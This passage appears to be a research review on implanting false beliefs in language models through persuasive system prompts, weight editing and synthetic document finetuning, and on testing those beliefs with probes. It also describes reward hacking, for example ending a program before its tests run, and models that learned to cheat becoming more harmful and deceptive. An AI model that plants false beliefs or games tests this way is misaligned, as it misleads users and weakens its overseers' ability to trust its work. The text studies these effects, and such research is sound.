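Someone who has read the Sherlock Holmes stories can say where Holmes lives, and correct a person who puts him in Paris, without believing that Holmes existed. A language model might treat the Andoria sentence the same way, answering every question about Copperton correctly but only as it would answer questions about a novel. It might also repeat the sentence without treating it as a claim, as Hase and colleagues' small model seemed to do with the sentence about Grace Stone Coates.

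We can test whether a model treats a fact as true by changing the setting. If it does, the fact should affect its answers everywhere, but if it treats the fact only as part of a story or a role, it should stop using the fact once someone asks what is really the case.

### Four conditions for belief

A language model trained only to predict the next word may still keep track of which statements are true, because this improves its predictions. Some researchers doubt that such a model can believe anything, but *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) argues that they confuse what training rewards with how the trained model achieves it. Similarly, evolution favoured humans who left descendants, and humans came to track the truth about many things along the way.

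One proposal is to look in the hidden states for something that marks a statement as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. Whether it counts as belief-like depends on four conditions, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | What it means for Andoria |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | On settled questions the model should know, the readout is mostly right | Nothing directly, but it shows whether the readout works on other facts |
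| Coherence | The readout agrees across rewordings and reverses for a negation | "Copperton is not the capital of Andoria" reads as false |
| Uniformity | The same readout works for different subjects | A probe fitted on other subjects also works on Andoria |
| Use | The model relies on the representation when it writes | Changing "true" to "false" inside the model changes where it sends a diplomat |

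The last three conditions apply directly to a newly taught claim. Accuracy can't show whether the model believes the claim, because it may be false. The coherence tests described earlier compared a model's answers, but the coherence condition also applies to what a probe reads from its hidden states.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time. On the standard Bayesian view, a person who learns E should replace her old probabilities P₀ with P₁ = P₀(· | E), the probabilities she already held on the assumption that E is true. Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to require this of a model whose weights are changing. Their conditions can therefore help show whether a model believes the Andoria sentence after training, but not whether it had good reason to start believing it.

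### Teaching a model the wrong oven temperature

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured belief depth, which is how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from a model's original training. It has three parts: generality (whether the model uses the claim in related tasks), robustness (whether the claim survives scrutiny) and internal representation (whether the hidden states for the claim resemble those for known truths). They implanted 24 false claims, spanning four levels of plausibility, in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time.

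| Grade | Example | Conflict with what the model knew |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cut-off | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Before the cut-off | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge |
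| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

Another of their claims is that the standard temperature for baking cakes is 450 °F (232 °C) instead of 350 °F (177 °C). For each claim, the researchers had a several-paragraph description of a world where it was true, with supporting background and likely consequences. They then compared three ways of getting the model to accept the claim.

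The simplest method was a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim, and the researchers kept the most effective. For the second method, they broke the description into single-sentence claims and wrote these into the model's weights with AlphaEdit. The third was synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many generated documents written as if a claim were true. The researchers used 40,000 documents per claim, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, each about 500 tokens long. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model would not bring up the claim's topic in unrelated conversations.

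### From a smart oven to a maintenance budget

To test generality, Slocum and colleagues gave the model practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe. They also asked about consequences without mentioning the claim, for example which temperature-related safety rules a commercial bakery needs. The test furthest from the claim was a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from a few assumptions) of a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. The budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Memorising "450" alone would not be expected to change the estimate.

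Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. Models trained on documents and models with a system prompt both applied the claims widely, though they applied egregiously false claims less reliably in practical tasks. The false law of gravity even affected one model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

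Direct edits generalised poorly. They often implanted one aspect or consequence of a claim without the rest, and adding more rewordings of each sentence did not consistently help. AlphaEdit ties the hidden state at the subject of a sentence to a new object, so it works best when the subject and object are short and close together. But a reader can't tell which amendment is meant in a sentence as short as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%". The poor generalisation is therefore partly due to the editing method, so it is weaker evidence about what a model can learn by training on single sentences.

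Slocum and colleagues report the closest test of simple statements in an appendix. They kept the number of training texts at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, all 40,000 texts were paraphrases of the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but did much worse when they had to apply the claim elsewhere. This fits O'Neill and colleagues' finding that repetition can leave a model able to state a fact but not use it.

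Even this comparison probably overstates how well simple statements work, because the paraphrased description included background and consequences that "The capital of Andoria is Copperton" lacks. It may also overstate how well the varied documents work, since some of them may have contained parts of the answers.

### Defending the claim

To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that treated the claim as true, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the claim over four turns. Models given the claim in a system prompt often abandoned it, while models trained on documents mostly kept it. Some of the models trained on documents tried to persuade Claude Sonnet 4 with details from the invented background.

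Models trained on egregiously false claims did not treat them as true in every context. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but flagged it as an error when asked to check a text. It is hard to say that this model believes the law, since it fails the coherence condition on the basic question of whether the law is true.

Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers repeated the test on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from 2025, with six of the claims and up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning. Models changed position on a claim while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one case the reasoning included the common advice of 350 °F but still ended with 450 °F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training does little to reward models for questioning firmly held beliefs, so a model trained more on this might do better.

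Training tended to work better on claims that already seemed plausible to the original model. The probability that this model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions predicted most of the later scores with an r² of about 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But training explains less of the high scores for events after the cut-off than it seems to, because the researchers had chosen surprising real events. Their false versions often said that the event had not happened, which the original model already rated as likely.

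By this measure, a model should readily treat the Andoria sentence as true, though it could treat Copperton as the capital and still classify the country as fictional.

### Does a truth probe detect truth?

To measure the third part of belief depth, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell true from false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted claims. They counted a success only when the probe labelled the false claim true and the real fact false. Both system prompts and documents worked well for most claims, but not for the most egregious ones.

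The probe may track something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that in any usable set of test sentences, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. They had tested earlier probes by Azaria and Mitchell that seemed to detect truth with more than 80 per cent accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. After a model has been trained on 40,000 documents about hot ovens, a similar probe might label "cakes bake at 450 °F" as true only because the statement has become familiar.

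The results for system prompts strengthen this objection. The probe labelled claims from the system prompt as true, yet the models often abandoned them under pressure. The probe may have detected what is assumed in the current text rather than what the model would maintain if challenged.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply by requiring several conditions at once. Familiarity is a poor explanation for a probe that handles negations, works on new subjects and finds a direction that changes the model's answers when researchers edit it. They cite experiments in which Marks and Tegmark made such edits, but the same experiments showed that the direction for truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity.

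Slocum and colleagues also built a stricter probe for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the model and added 20 subjects with no implanted claims. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects to separate true from false statements, counting the implanted falsehoods as false, and tested it on the remaining subject. Including implanted true claims made it harder for the probe to succeed just by recognising what had come from synthetic documents.

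This probe still caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the claims about events after the cut-off and three of the five about events before it. A linear probe had no general way to distinguish these missed claims from real knowledge using the model's hidden states.

The probe may flag a claim that the model believes. When the researchers broke the probe down into more interpretable features, some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents used words for surprise more often than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may have been detecting their style. The model may also disbelieve a claim that the probe doesn't flag, since it could represent the claim as doubtful in a way that no linear probe would find.

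### Training on documents marked as false

Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents that each included a line saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed which parts were false. Both warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. A person who read thousands of articles with such warnings would learn what the articles said without believing it. When asked directly, the models could recognise from the warning that the documents were false, but they evidently didn't apply this during training.

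An instruction to pretend worked much better. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began by listing the false facts and telling it to act as if they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claims. They suspect that training had changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers. The same kind of instruction was less effective at the top of documents than in conversations.

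In a post on the forum LessWrong, the user gabeorosan describes informal experiments with similar results. A plain statement that the document below was false had little effect. The models believed the claims less when the text named a known fiction author as the source or had a credible expert deny them. The user suggests that this is because such framings look more like ordinary text. The evidence is thin, but labelling a sentence as fiction may work better when the label resembles one in a real book.

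Models in these experiments accept plausible claims more readily than absurd ones, as a Bayesian reasoner would. But a Bayesian would also consider the source, and when Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, the models' belief hardly changed. Their belief seems to come largely from the assertion itself, so a model's acceptance of a taught sentence is poor evidence that it has weighed whether the sentence is true.

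### Facts that hold only in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to get the effect of document training without a new training run for each claim. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each document's fact before it in a special field of the prompt. They wanted the model to believe any new fact that later appeared in that field, even that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it.

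On simple questions about new facts, Qwen3-8B's belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. In some tests of indirect consequences, it did nearly as well as models trained on documents about the single fact being tested. But it backed down more often than they did when a user twice insisted that reliable sources said the opposite. Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt helped, but it still fell short. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the facts about 90 per cent of the time but did so without citing the prompt at most 20 per cent of the time.

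In other experiments, models have mostly used facts in the prompt more flexibly than facts in the weights, but here they maintained the facts in the weights better under pressure. Maintaining a fact under pressure is a separate ability from reasoning with it, and training on documents seems to produce that ability better than a prompt does.

Sutradhar and Roger also tried an alternative to truth probes, a "Jacobian lens" that translates a hidden state from the middle of the model into the words it would make more likely at the output. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared while the model answered. These words were prominent when the original model was given a false fact in its prompt. In the trained model, they were about as weak as when it recalled true facts. The lens doesn't need to be trained on true and false sentences, so it avoids one source of the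 problem with probes. But the same model gave up the false fact fairly easily under pressure, so weak signals for these words don't guarantee a firm belief.

Their last test raises a problem for document training. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional and calculated

reality separation = average p(real) for 24 real things − average p(real) for 24 fictional things.

A perfect score is 1, and 0 means the model can't tell them apart. The model that was given its facts in the prompt kept most of the original ability, but models trained on documents about a single false fact lost it. If such a model also calls Hogwarts real, its statement that the implanted fact is true is weaker evidence of belief, because the model may have become more willing to call things real in general. A belief test for Andoria should therefore include other invented countries that the training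 never mentioned.

### What a belief does in later training

Most of these tests examine a model after training ends. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked whether an implanted belief also affects what the model learns next. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by ending a program before any test can run. Earlier work had found that models that learn to reward hack can also become harmful in unrelated ways, such as deceiving users. A prompt during training that calls the hacking acceptable can prevent this unrelated harmful behavior, apparently because the model then has no reason to classify its own conduct as bad.

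Jose and Stastny tried to implant the same message beforehand. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The trained model passed versions of Slocum's behavioural tests. It described reward hacking favourably, applied the idea in related tasks and defended it in debate more than the original model did. The researchers then rewarded it for solving 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so it had to cheat to succeed.

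After learning to cheat, the model became more harmful elsewhere than models that had never read the documents, which should not have happened if it had fully absorbed the message. Its average misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. Models that had the message in their prompt while learning to cheat scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

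A second experiment shows that training on documents can affect later learning. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After this model learned to cheat, it cited consequences much more often to justify its moral judgements. Learning to cheat had not had this effect on the original model. The researchers conclude that training on documents can create a new association but does not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They suggest that the first set of documents may even have strengthened that link.

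The result comes from one model and one set of problems, and "reward hacking is acceptable" is partly a value judgement. A model might treat the claim that cheating helps developers as true and still associate cheating with dishonesty. The result is therefore weak evidence that the beliefs about cakes or Roman concrete are equally shallow.

The distinction between new and old associations suggests that the two kinds of stated fact might affect later training differently. The Andoria sentence creates a link where none existed, so later training could plausibly build on it. "The capital of France is Lyon" has to displace an existing link, so a model might defend Lyon in every conversation and still learn from later training as if the capital were Paris.
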